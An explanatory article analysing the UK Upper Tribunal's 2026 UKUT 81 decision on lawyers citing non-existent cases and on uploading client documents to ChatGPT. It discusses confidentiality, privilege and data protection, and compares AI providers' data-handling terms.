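# The 2026 UK tribunal ruling on putting confidential client documents into ChatGPT

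## The tribunal, the lawyers' duties and the AI tools involved

On 19 February 2026 the UK's Upper Tribunal published a decision about lawyers who had cited court cases that do not exist. The three judges also remarked that a lawyer who puts a client's documents into an AI tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. They said this breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, which is the client's right to keep dealings with a lawyer private from opponents and courts. One of the lawyers before them, Tahir Mohammed, had admitted using ChatGPT to improve emails to clients and to summarise letters from the Home Office, the government department that decides immigration cases. The tribunal sat on 15 October and 5 November 2025 and dated its decision 17 November 2025.

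In the decision's full title, *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, not the country. Some lawyers prefer *Munir*, after Fiza Munir, the applicant in a second case that the Upper Tribunal decided with it. The least confusing name is the decision's number, UKUT 81. Peter Lee, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, writes in the Law Gazette that it is probably the first UK judgment to link AI tools and the loss of privilege so explicitly. He adds that the link is an observation, which lawyers call *obiter*. The result did not depend on it, so later courts are free to disagree.

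### The Upper Tribunal and its power over lawyers

The Upper Tribunal has four chambers. The Immigration and Asylum Chamber, as its page on the government's website explains, hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal about visas, asylum and the right to enter or stay. It also hears judicial reviews, in which a person argues that a Home Office decision was unlawful. UKUT 81 joined one case of each sort: the anonymous appellant wanted permission to appeal, and Munir, a student from Pakistan, sought judicial review of a refusal to let her remain. (The immigration news service EIN, in *Upper Tribunal issues further stern warning for immigration practitioners on AI misuse*, describes both as judicial reviews.)

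The lawyers came before the panel for a Hamid hearing, in which a court or tribunal examines lawyers' conduct and decides whether to report them to their regulator. Neither client's right to stay was at issue. The name comes from *Hamid v Secretary of State for The Home Department*, a High Court case of 30 October 2012. *Hamid Principles in the Upper Tribunal*, by Alistair Mills, describes how judges had lost patience with immigration claims that were hopeless, misleading or made far too late. Sir John Thomas warned that the court would "not hesitate" to refer those responsible to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales.

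The High Court derives this power from its inherent authority over its own procedure, which includes making sure that the lawyers who appear before it behave properly. A tribunal is created by statute and needs another source for the power. Section 25 of the *Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007* gives the Upper Tribunal the High Court's powers to summon and question witnesses, to make people hand over documents, and to deal with "all other matters incidental to the Upper Tribunal's functions". The judges in UKUT 81 relied on that last phrase. An earlier panel, in the Upper Tribunal's *Shrestha & Ors v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2018), had claimed an inherent jurisdiction like the High Court's. The difference seems to matter little. A press summary from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2018) records the High Court's view, in a case called *Sathivel*, that the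 Hamid principle applies equally to the immigration tribunal. The High Court's *Qazim Tota v Secretary of State for the Home Department* extends the principle beyond immigration to every kind of case.

*Shrestha* is a fairly typical example of how tribunals used the power before AI was involved. Harrow Solicitors had brought 36 judicial reviews since January 2017. Judges had found eleven totally without merit and refused to admit nine more. The tribunal sent its files to the SRA and gave two reasons for policing such work: hopeless claims waste judges' time and clients' money while better cases wait, and competent immigration solicitors suffer if the public cannot trust that bad ones will be dealt with.

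The procedure usually starts when a judge notices something wrong in the papers. In Munir's case the tribunal first ordered her solicitors only to name the author of the grounds, then ordered the firm to "show cause" (argue why the tribunal should not report it to the SRA). Mohammed's firm was asked in one notice for both the author's name and an explanation. If the answer does not satisfy the judge, the lawyer may have to attend a hearing and answer the panel's questions. A referral does not settle whether the lawyer is guilty of misconduct. The tribunal in *Shrestha* adopted the High Court's statement that the SRA is independent and forms its own conclusions. A Hamid hearing also differs from an ordinary dispute about privilege, in which one side demands a document and the other resists.

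The Immigration Advice Authority (IAA), until recently the Office of the Immigration Services Commissioner, regulates immigration advisers who are not solicitors. Mohammed answered to both the IAA and the solicitors' regulator because he ran his own immigration practice as an accredited adviser and also worked as a consultant solicitor at another firm.

### Ayinde and the false citations

The standard that the panel applied to false citations came from *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a High Court judgment given five months earlier, on 6 June 2025, by Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson. The judgment dealt with lawyers in two cases. In the first, a barrister acting for a man who needed housing had cited five decisions that do not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She denied having used AI for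 her research, and the court did not think she had given a coherent account of where the cases came from. The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank. A court assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 were to cases that do not exist. One invented decision carried the name of the judge who was dealing with the application. The client had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

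The court warned the whole profession that free tools such as ChatGPT cannot do reliable legal research, and that lawyers who use them must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Much the same warning had appeared in professional guidance since 2023, and the judges thought that more guidance would not be enough by itself. They told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and said the court would ask at future Hamid hearings whether they had.

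A court's sanctions range from criticising a lawyer in public to referring the lawyer to the police. The High Court said that where a lawyer puts false citations before a court, with or without AI, a referral to the regulator is "likely to be appropriate". Judges should consider how the false material got in, how promptly and truthfully the lawyer explained it, the burden on everyone else and the effect on the case. Public criticism alone will rarely be enough. The court referred the barrister and both solicitors, although the barrister and one of the solicitors had already reported themselves.

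All of this concerns what lawyers take from an AI tool and put before a judge. *Ayinde* contains much less about what they enter into one. The court noted in one sentence that the official guidance for judges, which it considered just as relevant to lawyers, is not to enter information into a public AI tool unless it is already in the public domain. The test for referral in *Ayinde* therefore does not cover a lawyer who uploads a client's letter and cites only genuine cases. In UKUT 81, the judges went further and said that an upload might itself justify a referral.

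### Confidentiality, privilege and data protection

The remark in UKUT 81 links one upload to a breach of confidentiality, a loss of privilege and the data protection regulator in a single sentence, and reports of the decision, including EIN's, condense it further. Confidentiality, privilege and data protection are separate bodies of rules that protect different things, and a lawyer can break one without breaking another.

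The duty of confidentiality is a lawyer's obligation to keep a client's affairs secret unless the client consents to disclosure or the law requires or permits it. The SRA's *Confidentiality of client information* describes the duty as strict, meaning that taking all reasonable steps is not enough, and the lawyer must also not misuse the information. The duty continues after the lawyer's engagement ends and after the client dies. It also applies wherever the information came from, which is important in immigration work. For example, if an asylum file contains a Home Office refusal letter recording that the client is gay, the solicitor may not show it to the client's cousin, even though the Home Office wrote it. A lawyer who does so risks disciplinary action and possibly a civil claim.

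Legal privilege is narrower and stronger. It lets the client withhold certain confidential communications even from a court. The Law Society's *Legal professional privilege* divides it in two:

- **Legal advice privilege** covers communications between lawyer and client whose sole or dominant purpose is giving or receiving legal advice.
- **Litigation privilege** covers communications that the lawyer or client has with third parties, if their sole or dominant purpose is to conduct adversarial litigation that has begun or is reasonably in prospect.

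If a solicitor emails an asylum seeker to say that her appeal is weak because she gave different dates in two interviews, the email is privileged. The Home Office can't make her hand it over, even though it would be very useful to them. A document can be confidential without being privileged. The SRA gives the example of a man who went to his solicitors' office after an alleged assault. The police wanted to know when he had arrived, and the firm claimed privilege. The court held that his arrival time was not privileged because it was not a communication for the purpose of legal advice.

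Privilege belongs to the client. According to the SRA, only the client, not the firm, can waive it (give it up). The Law Society notes that a client may do so expressly or by implication. With a limited waiver, the client shares a document with some people but keeps the privilege against everyone else.

Data protection law, enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. It requires a lawful basis for using the data, limits how long an organisation may keep them, and gives rights to the people they concern. A law firm owes duties to these people even if they are not its clients. For example, a marriage visa application usually contains the payslips of the client's husband or wife, who may never have met the solicitor. The client's agreement to an upload does not count as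 the spouse's agreement. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to someone disclosing or seeing them without authority.

Confidentiality, privilege and data protection overlap somewhat. The SRA traces the duty of confidentiality partly to data protection legislation, which makes some exceptions for privileged material. But breach of confidentiality and loss of privilege have clearly different consequences. A lawyer who breaches confidentiality wrongs the client and is answerable for it. If privilege is lost, the Home Office may be able to obtain the email about the two interviews, even if nobody is penalised.

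### Consumer tools, enterprise tools and "open source"

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. When a solicitor pastes in a letter and asks for a summary, the text goes to the provider's computers, where the model generates the reply. The terms of service largely determine what the provider may then do with the letter. A consumer AI tool is a chatbot that a company offers to the public on standard terms, whether free or paid. An enterprise AI tool comes under a business contract that restricts what the provider may do with the customer's data.

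The judges in UKUT 81 had something like this in mind, but they called ChatGPT an "open source" tool and contrasted it with "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot. In software, "open source" has a different meaning. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* bases it on the freedom to use, study, share and modify a system. InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024) reports that the organisation spent two years settling how those freedoms apply to AI. Anyone can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI does not release the system that runs it, so in the ordinary software sense it is as closed as Copilot.

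The label "open source" can mislead a careful lawyer. A firm can run a genuinely open-source model on its own computers, so the client's letter need not leave the building. Read literally, the tribunal's remark would rule out that arrangement and allow any proprietary chatbot, whatever its terms. In the Law Gazette, Lee advises reading "open source" as public or consumer tools, which is surely what the judges meant.

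Better wording was available in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), dated a week before the first hearing, which refers to a "public AI chatbot". It advises judges to regard anything they enter into one "as being published to all the world". The New Law Journal's *Judges advised on AI* (2023) shows that this phrase dates from the first version of the guidance. The guidance uses it to advise judges how cautious to be, but UKUT 81 presents a similar idea as fact, stating that uploading a document places it in the public domain. The choice of Copilot as the safe example may also come from the guidance, since an earlier edition, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) issued in April, introduced Microsoft's Copilot Chat as a "private AI tool" on judges' own devices.

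A lawyer cannot tell from price or brand alone which sort of tool they are using. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice of 17 August 2026, cautions that both free and paid tools may lack the safeguards needed for client confidentiality. Microsoft offers versions of Copilot to both the general public and businesses, and OpenAI also sells ChatGPT under business contracts.

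## What the lawyers did and what the tribunal said

### Tahir Mohammed and the Horleston case

Mohammed drafted the anonymous appellant's grounds of appeal on 17 March 2025. He cited a Court of Appeal decision called *Horleston*, on whether a person's own state can protect them from the harm they fear. No such case exists, and the reference number he gave belongs to a dispute in South Tyneside about equal pay for female support staff. In September 2025 the Upper Tribunal ordered his firm, TMF Immigration Lawyers, to explain the citation and to state whether ChatGPT or a similar model had drafted the grounds.

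He replied the same day. He attributed the citation to "human error" and a failure to double-check, and confirmed "unequivocally" that no such model had drafted the grounds. He said the firm's policy was not to use AI for grounds, submissions or skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's case), but that it occasionally used AI for "administrative tasks such as summarising decision letters". This is the first sign in the judgment of the practice the judges later criticised, and he seems to have offered it as reassurance.

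In a witness statement on 10 October, he was less certain. He had checked his browsing history and still could not explain where *Horleston* came from, so he could no longer rule out that AI had invented it. He said the IAA had issued no specific guidance on AI. He had been reading the SRA's material instead, and had told his staff to stop using AI tools for any of the firm's work. On 14 October he reported himself to both regulators for citing a case that did not exist.

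At the hearing the panel told him straight away that it would not report him to the IAA, because he had already reported himself. It then asked him questions, partly hoping to give guidance to others. His best guess about *Horleston* was that he had accidentally clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search. He also said he had drafted emails to clients explaining Home Office decisions and put them into ChatGPT to improve them, and had uploaded the Home Office's decision letters to get summaries for clients. He told the panel he now realised this was a data breach, and that he would inform the clients, the IAA and the SRA.

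The judgment contains almost nothing more about the uploads. It does not record how many letters he uploaded or when, whether the appellant's own letter was among them, whether he paid for ChatGPT, or what settings he used.

The judges examined the false citation much more closely. They asked Google's AI about *Horleston* themselves, and each time they changed the wording slightly, it named a different set of Court of Appeal judges who had supposedly decided the case. All the judges it named were plausible, since they had been sitting in that court at the time. The panel concluded that Google's AI is as likely as ChatGPT to mislead a lawyer doing research. The judges reported no similar experiment on what ChatGPT does with an uploaded letter.

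The panel added that it would have referred Mohammed if he had not reported himself. The reason it gave was the false citation.

### Zubair Rasheed and his brother's grounds

Fiza Munir's claim for judicial review came with twenty single-spaced pages of grounds that no individual had signed. When Judge Blundell refused her permission in August 2025, he found that he could not trace four of the authorities as cited. One was a garbled version of one of his own decisions. The grounds attributed it to the wrong court and relied on it for a point that was not part of his reasoning. He ordered the compliance officer at her solicitors, City Law Practice, to name the person who wrote the grounds.

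Zubair Rasheed was both the compliance officer and the solicitor named on the claim form. He named Waheed Malik, a "part-time trainee lawyer" who had worked from an outdated template, blogs and his own notes. Rasheed said he had not made his usual checks because his mother was ill. Under questioning at the hearing on 5 November, he described Malik as a "very junior caseworker" and then revealed that Malik was his brother. His medical evidence placed his mother's illness in August, two months after the firm had filed the claim. He offered to show the judges a spreadsheet of who had worked on each case, but when he handed up his laptop, there was no entry for Munir's case. He thought the firm had deleted the entry in March, three months before the claim began.

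The panel referred Rasheed to the SRA for the false citations and for failing to supervise his brother. It considered a supervisor who misses a junior's invented cases likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses their own, because the supervisor also fails the junior. It is a little unclear whether AI produced the four citations. Rasheed blamed the template in his written account and told the panel that his staff had no means of using AI. The judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. But according to the judgment, Rasheed also accepted that his brother had relied on AI-generated citations.

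Nothing in the judgment suggests that Rasheed or Malik put a client's documents into a chatbot. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* correctly attributes the uploading to Mohammed alone. Enyo Law's *AI on trial* refers to uploading "by the solicitors", which makes it sound as if both had done it. Calling the decision *Munir* probably adds to the confusion, because it links the remark about uploading to a client whose papers nobody is known to have uploaded.

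### Three versions of the remark

The judges stated their view of uploading three times: in paragraph 21, at the end of the discussion of Mohammed; in paragraph 60, as the last of four general conclusions; and in headnote 4, part of the summary at the top of the decision. Each time, they said that uploading a document to ChatGPT or something similar puts it "on the internet in the public domain", and that the lawyer who does so "thus" breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. The rest of the wording varies, as the table shows.

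| | Paragraph 21 | Paragraph 60 | Headnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | "client letters and decision letters from the Home Office" | "confidential documents" | "confidential documents" |
| **The lawyer's regulator** | The lawyer needs to tell the regulator | The upload "might itself warrant referral to the regulatory body" | The upload "might itself warrant referral to the SRA" |
| **The ICO** | The lawyer would "be advised to consult" the ICO | A referral to the ICO should follow "in any event" | A referral to the ICO should follow "in any event" |
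| **Safe alternative** | "Closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot | None given | None given |

Paragraph 21, a comment on an immigration adviser's letters, roughly describes what Mohammed had done. Paragraph 60 turns that comment into a much broader warning to every lawyer, since "confidential documents" could include a draft contract or a witness statement in a divorce.

The advice about whom to tell is harder to follow, because paragraphs 21 and 60 differ on which report is required. Under paragraph 21, a lawyer must tell the regulator and is only advised to consult the ICO. Under paragraph 60, the upload should be referred to the ICO in any case, and a referral to the regulator is only a possibility. The judges may have had different kinds of report in mind, since paragraph 21 is about lawyers who report themselves, while "referral" in a Hamid decision usually means a report by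 the tribunal. On that reading, a lawyer would have to report every upload, and the tribunal would report only some of them. But this does not explain the difference over the ICO, because advice to consult an office is not the same as a referral to it. The judges cite no data protection law for either version, so a solicitor who discovers an upload has to look elsewhere for what the law requires.

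The headnote also replaces "regulatory body" with "SRA". This is odd, because the tribunal had called the first hearing to decide whether to report Mohammed to the IAA. An immigration adviser who read just the headnote might think the warning applied only to solicitors.

All three versions depend on the word "thus". The judges' only reason for thinking that an upload breaches confidentiality or waives privilege is their claim that the document is now on the internet in the public domain. If that claim about ChatGPT is wrong, the conclusions might still be right, but they would need another argument.

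Commentators mostly quote paragraph 60 or the headnote. Linklaters' *A waiver of privilege*, for instance, reproduces the wording that includes "SRA". Readers of these quotations see the firmer line on the ICO but not the sentence about Copilot.

### Copilot and specialist legal AI

In that sentence the judges wrote that "closed source" tools "which do not place information in the public domain, such as Microsoft Copilot", can do jobs like summarising "without these risks". So the panel faulted Mohammed for using the wrong tool, and had no objection to his using AI to summarise a letter. The AI guidance for judges also lists composing and summarising emails among the tasks that AI can do.

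In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Peter Fields thinks the panel was right about Copilot "by accident". A document that a lawyer gives to Copilot also leaves the firm's computers. Microsoft's contractual promises protect it, but the panel did not examine those promises. Fields therefore reads the judges as saying only that putting information in the public domain waives privilege, and as assuming, without deciding, that consumer AI tools do this and enterprise AI tools do not. This seems the most useful reading, because whether a particular tool exposes a document then becomes a matter for evidence.

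Paragraph 18 is more favourable to AI than most summaries of the decision suggest. The judges wrote that they did not regard the use of legal AI programs by properly trained professionals as "anything other than a step forward in legal practice". They thought the current software was "of enormous benefit" in legal research and useful in large disclosure exercises, where lawyers search many documents for those they must show the other side. They warned about "non-specialist" AI, whose results lawyers must check rigorously.

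The judges praised specialist tools for their accuracy and Copilot for keeping information private. Copilot is a general-purpose assistant, so on the panel's account a solicitor could safely give it a Home Office letter to summarise but would still have to check every case it cited. A specialist research tool with careless terms of service would be more accurate on case law but less safe for confidential documents.

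### How much authority the remark has

Only the reasoning needed to reach a judgment's result binds later courts. One rough test is whether deleting a passage would change the outcome. Without paragraphs 21 and 60, the panel would still have referred Rasheed, whose case involved no uploading. It would still not have referred Mohammed, who had already reported himself and had been told at the start of the hearing that the panel would not report him to the IAA. The remark in those paragraphs is therefore *obiter*, as Lee wrote in the Law Gazette.

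The judges made this obiter remark without hearing full argument on the point, which limits its weight. The judgment lists only Mohammed's barrister and Rasheed, who represented himself, as appearing. It lists nobody for the Home Office, and neither OpenAI nor the clients whose privilege was supposedly lost had a representative. Mohammed had already conceded that he had caused a data breach, so he had little reason to contest the rest. The judgment cites no evidence about what ChatGPT does with an upload. Fields calls a technical assertion made in these conditions "the most fragile kind of dictum there is", a dictum being a judge's remark.

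Osborne Clarke's *AI tools and privilege in the UK* (2026) adds that nobody had asked the tribunal to decide whether any particular document had lost its privilege. A judge deciding whether the Home Office could see one of Mohammed's emails would have had a lawyer on each side and probably some evidence about the tool, but the panel had neither.

Upper Tribunal decisions do not bind the High Court, where many privilege disputes arise. Osborne Clarke and Ryan (2026), in *Using AI tools and legal privilege*, both describe them as highly persuasive, which means that a High Court judge will take them seriously and often follow them but can decline to. The First-tier Tribunal must follow the Upper Tribunal on points of law, but only those necessary to the decision. Osborne Clarke thinks the High Court could decide either way on uploads. A judge might distinguish typing something into a chatbot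 from posting it on the open internet, or might borrow a strict rule from patent law, under which information becomes public as soon as one person who is free to use it receives it.

The headnote is a summary that lawyers read first and quote freely, but it has no authority of its own. If it differs from the numbered paragraphs, the paragraphs prevail. Here the two are nearly identical, so the headnote's main effect is that more people see the remark.

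It is therefore too strong to say that the Upper Tribunal "ruled" that an upload waives privilege, though several law firms have written something close to this. Hill Dickinson's *One wrong click* reports what the tribunal "held" and says its conclusion "leaves little room for doubt". Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away* calls the decision a "test case", but lawyers usually bring a test case to settle a disputed question, and nobody had raised privilege here. To address false citations, the Upper Tribunal has changed its judicial review claim form, and a lawyer must now confirm that every cited authority exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the point made. But the judgment describes no new form or direction about uploads.

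The judges did more than mention the point in passing. They asked Mohammed about his practices because they hoped to guide others. They then moved his admission from the discussion of his case to their general conclusions, where they stated the point in what Ryan calls "clear and unqualified terms". The Upper Tribunal's web page for the decision, *UK and R (on the application of Munir) v Secretary of State* (2026), gives its status as "Reported", a label the chamber reserves for decisions it has selected for wider use.

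The remark can also affect lawyers without binding any court. A referral is only a report to a regulator, so a judge does not need a settled rule about privilege to make one. If a judge in the immigration chamber learned that a solicitor had pasted a client's asylum statement into the public version of ChatGPT, the solicitor would be unlikely to avoid a referral by arguing that paragraph 60 was obiter. People who need an authority also cite this decision because no other UK decision deals with the point. Fields notes that the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and the Law Society have both repeated the warning in their own material.

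Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court and head of its Chancery Division, is the most senior judge to discuss the remark in public, and he was a little more careful than the panel. He quoted paragraph 60 in full in a speech to City solicitors on 22 April 2026, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). He then allowed that lawyers might have more to say about "the precise factual position" of what people type into public systems. He was sure only that "one cannot assume that confidentiality is preserved". This is much weaker, and much easier to defend, than the claim that uploading a document puts it in the public domain. A speech is not a precedent either, but it suggests that the High Court would want to look at the facts.

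### The judges' own guidance on AI

The panel cited nothing to support its claim about the public domain. The most likely source is the guidance on AI that senior judges issue to everyone who sits in a court or tribunal. The first edition, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued on 12 December 2023, gave a reason for treating anything typed into a public chatbot as published. According to the guidance, chatbots remember what people type and can use it to answer other people's questions, so the text "could become publicly known".

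This is a precaution against something that might happen. Birss described the early worry similarly in his speech, saying that public systems were not secure because entering court data risked breaking data protection law and the system "would or could learn" from what judges typed.

The April 2025 edition keeps the sentence about publication, but it also contains advice that would make little sense if uploading a document literally published it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary told judges to turn off a chatbot's chat history where they could, which should keep their text out of the model's training and lead the provider to delete it permanently after 30 days. Changing a setting could not remove a document from the public domain. The Judiciary also told judges to assume that they were disclosing whatever they entered, even with the history turned off. That is sensible advice for a cautious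 judge, who loses little by following it, but a court deciding whether a client has lost a legal right would need to know what actually happened to the document.

The same edition, which introduced Copilot Chat, stated that judges' data would be secure and would not become public as long as they had signed in to their judicial accounts. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the accompanying announcement, included the same condition. In paragraph 21, the judges omit this condition and name Copilot as safe without specifying an account or version. Yet the 2023 guidance had listed Bing Chat as an example of a public chatbot, weeks after Microsoft renamed it Copilot.

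The third edition is dated 8 October 2025, but the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary released it on 31 October, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*. By then the panel had heard Mohammed but not Rasheed, so the judges presumably knew the April edition when Mohammed described his use of ChatGPT. The October edition no longer has a section on Copilot Chat, but Birss confirmed in April 2026 that judges still have a secure version of Copilot.

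The phrase "open source" may also have begun with the senior judges, although this is only a guess. Their statement introducing the 2023 guidance, which Inner Temple Library's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) quotes, described the public versions of AI tools as "open in nature", and that wording could easily have become "open source".

The link between the guidance and the remark is an inference. Tom Whittaker, in *AI and privilege*, points out that the judgment does not refer to the guidance and uses different terms. But the central idea is the same, and both name Copilot as the safe tool. The panel also took its standards from *Ayinde*, the High Court's judgment on false citations, which does mention the guidance.

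If the inference is right and the panel took its premise from the guidance, UKUT 81 does not independently support that premise. The only source would then be the guidance, which was advice to judges on what to assume about chatbots. Carter Camerons, however, presents the guidance as an early statement of the position and UKUT 81 as the decision that confirmed it.

### Later decisions

As of early December 2026, no later UK decision appears to have applied the remark to an actual document or cast doubt on it. Linklaters wrote in May 2026 that the Employment Tribunal had not yet produced any authority on AI and privilege. Around the middle of the year, HCR Law's *Legal professional privilege, generative AI and the workplace* still listed when courts will treat privilege as waived as an unresolved question.

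The Upper Tribunal has since addressed other problems with AI in two decisions, which Rose (2026) reports in *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*. One dealt with appeals under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens and some of their relatives stay in the UK after Brexit. The judges had seen bank statements, birth certificates and emails that looked authentic but were not genuine, and they warned that AI's ability to generate such material could threaten the integrity of the whole appeal system. The other decision concerned Sarker Solicitors, an East London firm where two people had reported themselves to the SRA for using AI to write grounds of appeal and a skeleton argument. Judge Keith, who had sat on the panel in UKUT 81, attributed the "serious procedural irregularities" more to the solicitors' misuse of AI than to AI itself.

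The lack of a decision on uploads shows little, because a court can rule on one only if an opponent finds out that a lawyer put a particular document into a chatbot and wants that document enough to fight for it. Lawyers do not normally tell the other side which software they use to edit their emails. Mohammed's use of ChatGPT came out only because a judge had looked for *Horleston*.

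## What happens to a document uploaded to a chatbot

The judges heard no evidence about what ChatGPT does with an uploaded letter, but much of it is set out in the terms that chatbot companies publish. Suppose the Home Office sends a letter refusing a client asylum, and a solicitor uploads it to a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a summary in plain English. The letter contains the client's name, date of birth and nationality, and her account of why she fled.

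### The letter's route through ChatGPT

The solicitor's browser encrypts the letter and sends it to OpenAI's servers, so her internet provider can see that she has connected to ChatGPT but cannot read the letter. OpenAI's systems decrypt it on arrival so that the model can process the text. OpenAI then has the letter in readable form, and parts of it may pass through the hosting and cloud companies that OpenAI uses. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers UK users, states that these vendors may handle personal data only to do their work for OpenAI.

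Software then splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. Six pages might come to 3,500 tokens. Anyone with the list can turn the numbers back into the exact text, so this step does not conceal it. For each token, the model looks up a row of numbers, called an embedding, that roughly represents how the token's meaning relates to those of other tokens. The model passes these rows through many layers of arithmetic to predict the summary one token at a time.

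All this takes seconds, and nobody has to read the letter. The calculation does not change the model that other users get. The system usually discards the intermediate numbers within hours. Automated filters may also scan the letter, since OpenAI reserves the right to monitor all user submissions to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Asylum claims often describe torture or sexual violence, so a filter might flag the letter even though the solicitor has broken none of OpenAI's rules.

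OpenAI saves a readable copy of the conversation, so the solicitor can open it a month later and find the summary and the letter. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in the account, possibly for years, until the user deletes it. OpenAI says in its guidance on consumer services that it keeps content on its own systems and its service providers' systems "in the US and around the world".

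The guidance allows a limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors to read that copy to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user, fix a fault, deal with legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI logs each access, and its contractors are under a duty of confidentiality. The chance that someone reads this particular letter is probably small, but the solicitor can't rule it out and would not normally hear about it. OpenAI asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", which would include an asylum file.

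OpenAI may also use the letter to train later models unless the solicitor has turned this off in her settings. Even if she has, rating the summary may allow OpenAI to train on the conversation, because its privacy policy permits this when training is on "or if you provide feedback". OpenAI separates training material from the user's account and de-identifies it. How much this protects the client depends on what OpenAI removes from the letter itself, since details such as an arrest in a small town on a particular date can identify someone even without a name.

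If the solicitor deletes the chat, it disappears from her account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI keeps data for longer if it needs it for security or legal reasons, and deleting the chat does not remove text that OpenAI has already de-identified for training. ChatGPT can also save an uploaded file separately, in an area called Library or Space. Deleting the chat does not delete that file, so the solicitor might remove the summary but leave the letter stored there.

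A ChatGPT user can choose a temporary chat, which stays out of the user's history. OpenAI does not train on these chats but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Without knowing Mohammed's settings, nobody outside his firm and OpenAI can say how long OpenAI kept his clients' letters.

### Embeddings and the readable copy

Fields, however, writes that "the original text is not what sits in the system" and that anything left behind is a set of numbers. He expects lawyers to use this as a defence, arguing that the upload disclosed nothing because nobody can read a list of coordinates. He replies that researchers can turn these numbers, called embeddings, back into text, a technique known as embedding inversion.

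Research supports him on this. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell recovered the exact wording of 92 per cent of 32-token passages, about two lines of a letter each, from their embeddings. Fields describes later Cornell work that did not need access to the model that produced the embeddings. The researchers recovered names, dates and financial details from corporate emails and medical records. The reconstructions were imperfect, but for some collections a separate model classified more than 80 per cent of them as leaking information from the original.

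But the defence fails simply because OpenAI keeps the letter as text. Fields is right that the model stores no copy, but the service built around it has to keep one so that users can reread their conversations. A hacker or member of staff with access to the saved chat could read the letter without having to reconstruct it.

His account also seems to conflate two kinds of embeddings: the temporary ones a model computes while processing text, and the ones search systems create and store. If a file is too long for the model to process at once, software may split it into passages, compute an embedding for each, and use these to find the passages closest in meaning to the user's question. The Cornell research concerns stored embeddings. Even then, the system normally stores the text alongside the embeddings, because the model needs the text to answer the question.

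Inversion matters more when somebody holds the embeddings without the text. A law firm might keep its documents on site and send only the embeddings to an outside search company, believing that the company has received nothing confidential. The research shows that the firm would be wrong. Inversion is a side issue for an ordinary upload to ChatGPT, and Fields's main argument does not need it. He thinks that the important event is the upload itself, when the material passes to a third party on that party's terms, and that those terms decide most of what follows.

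### Consumer and business terms

Those terms vary between companies and between versions of the same product. The table below compares four chatbots. Most of the entries for ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude give the terms of late 2026. The entries for Copilot and for Gemini in Google Workspace, Google's paid office suite, give the 2025 terms.

| Product | Training on chats | How long the provider keeps them | Reading by people | Disclosure to authorities |
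|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, personal** | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and training | When the law requires it, and sometimes at OpenAI's discretion |
| **ChatGPT Business and Enterprise** | No, unless the customer opts in | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; Enterprise customers can set a period | Authorised staff and contractors, for limited purposes | When the law requires it; OpenAI tells the customer if it lawfully can |
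| **Claude, personal** | If the user allows it | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for training; up to 2 years if flagged | Mainly flagged chats and feedback | Mainly when the law requires it |
| **Claude for Work and Enterprise** | No, by default | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Mainly flagged chats and feedback | When the law requires it; Anthropic tells the customer if it lawfully can |
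| **Gemini, personal** | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a reviewer has seen them | A sample of chats | When the law requires it |
| **Gemini in Google Workspace** | No, without the customer's permission | The customer's administrator decides | Not for training | Google normally sends the authority to the customer |
| **Copilot, personal** | Yes in most countries, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default | Some chats | When the law requires it |
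| **Microsoft 365 Copilot** | No | The customer's retention settings decide | Microsoft has opted out of routine human review for abuse | Microsoft normally sends the authority to the customer |

Gemini's consumer version looks the worst for a lawyer. Google's *Gemini* gives 18 months as the default before chats are deleted automatically. But Google (2025) explained that it keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, stored separately from the user's account, and that deleting activity does not delete them. Terms.Law (2026), an automated assessment of the terms, found that the same rule still applied in June 2026. Turning off Keep Activity cuts the normal storage period to 72 hours. Even then, Google (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers may help protect the company, its users and the public.

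How long Anthropic keeps consumer chats depends on the user's choices and on the company's filters. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of five years for de-identified chats that a user has allowed the company to train on. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat for breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. Users can withdraw permission for training, but their chats remain in any model that Anthropic has already trained on them.

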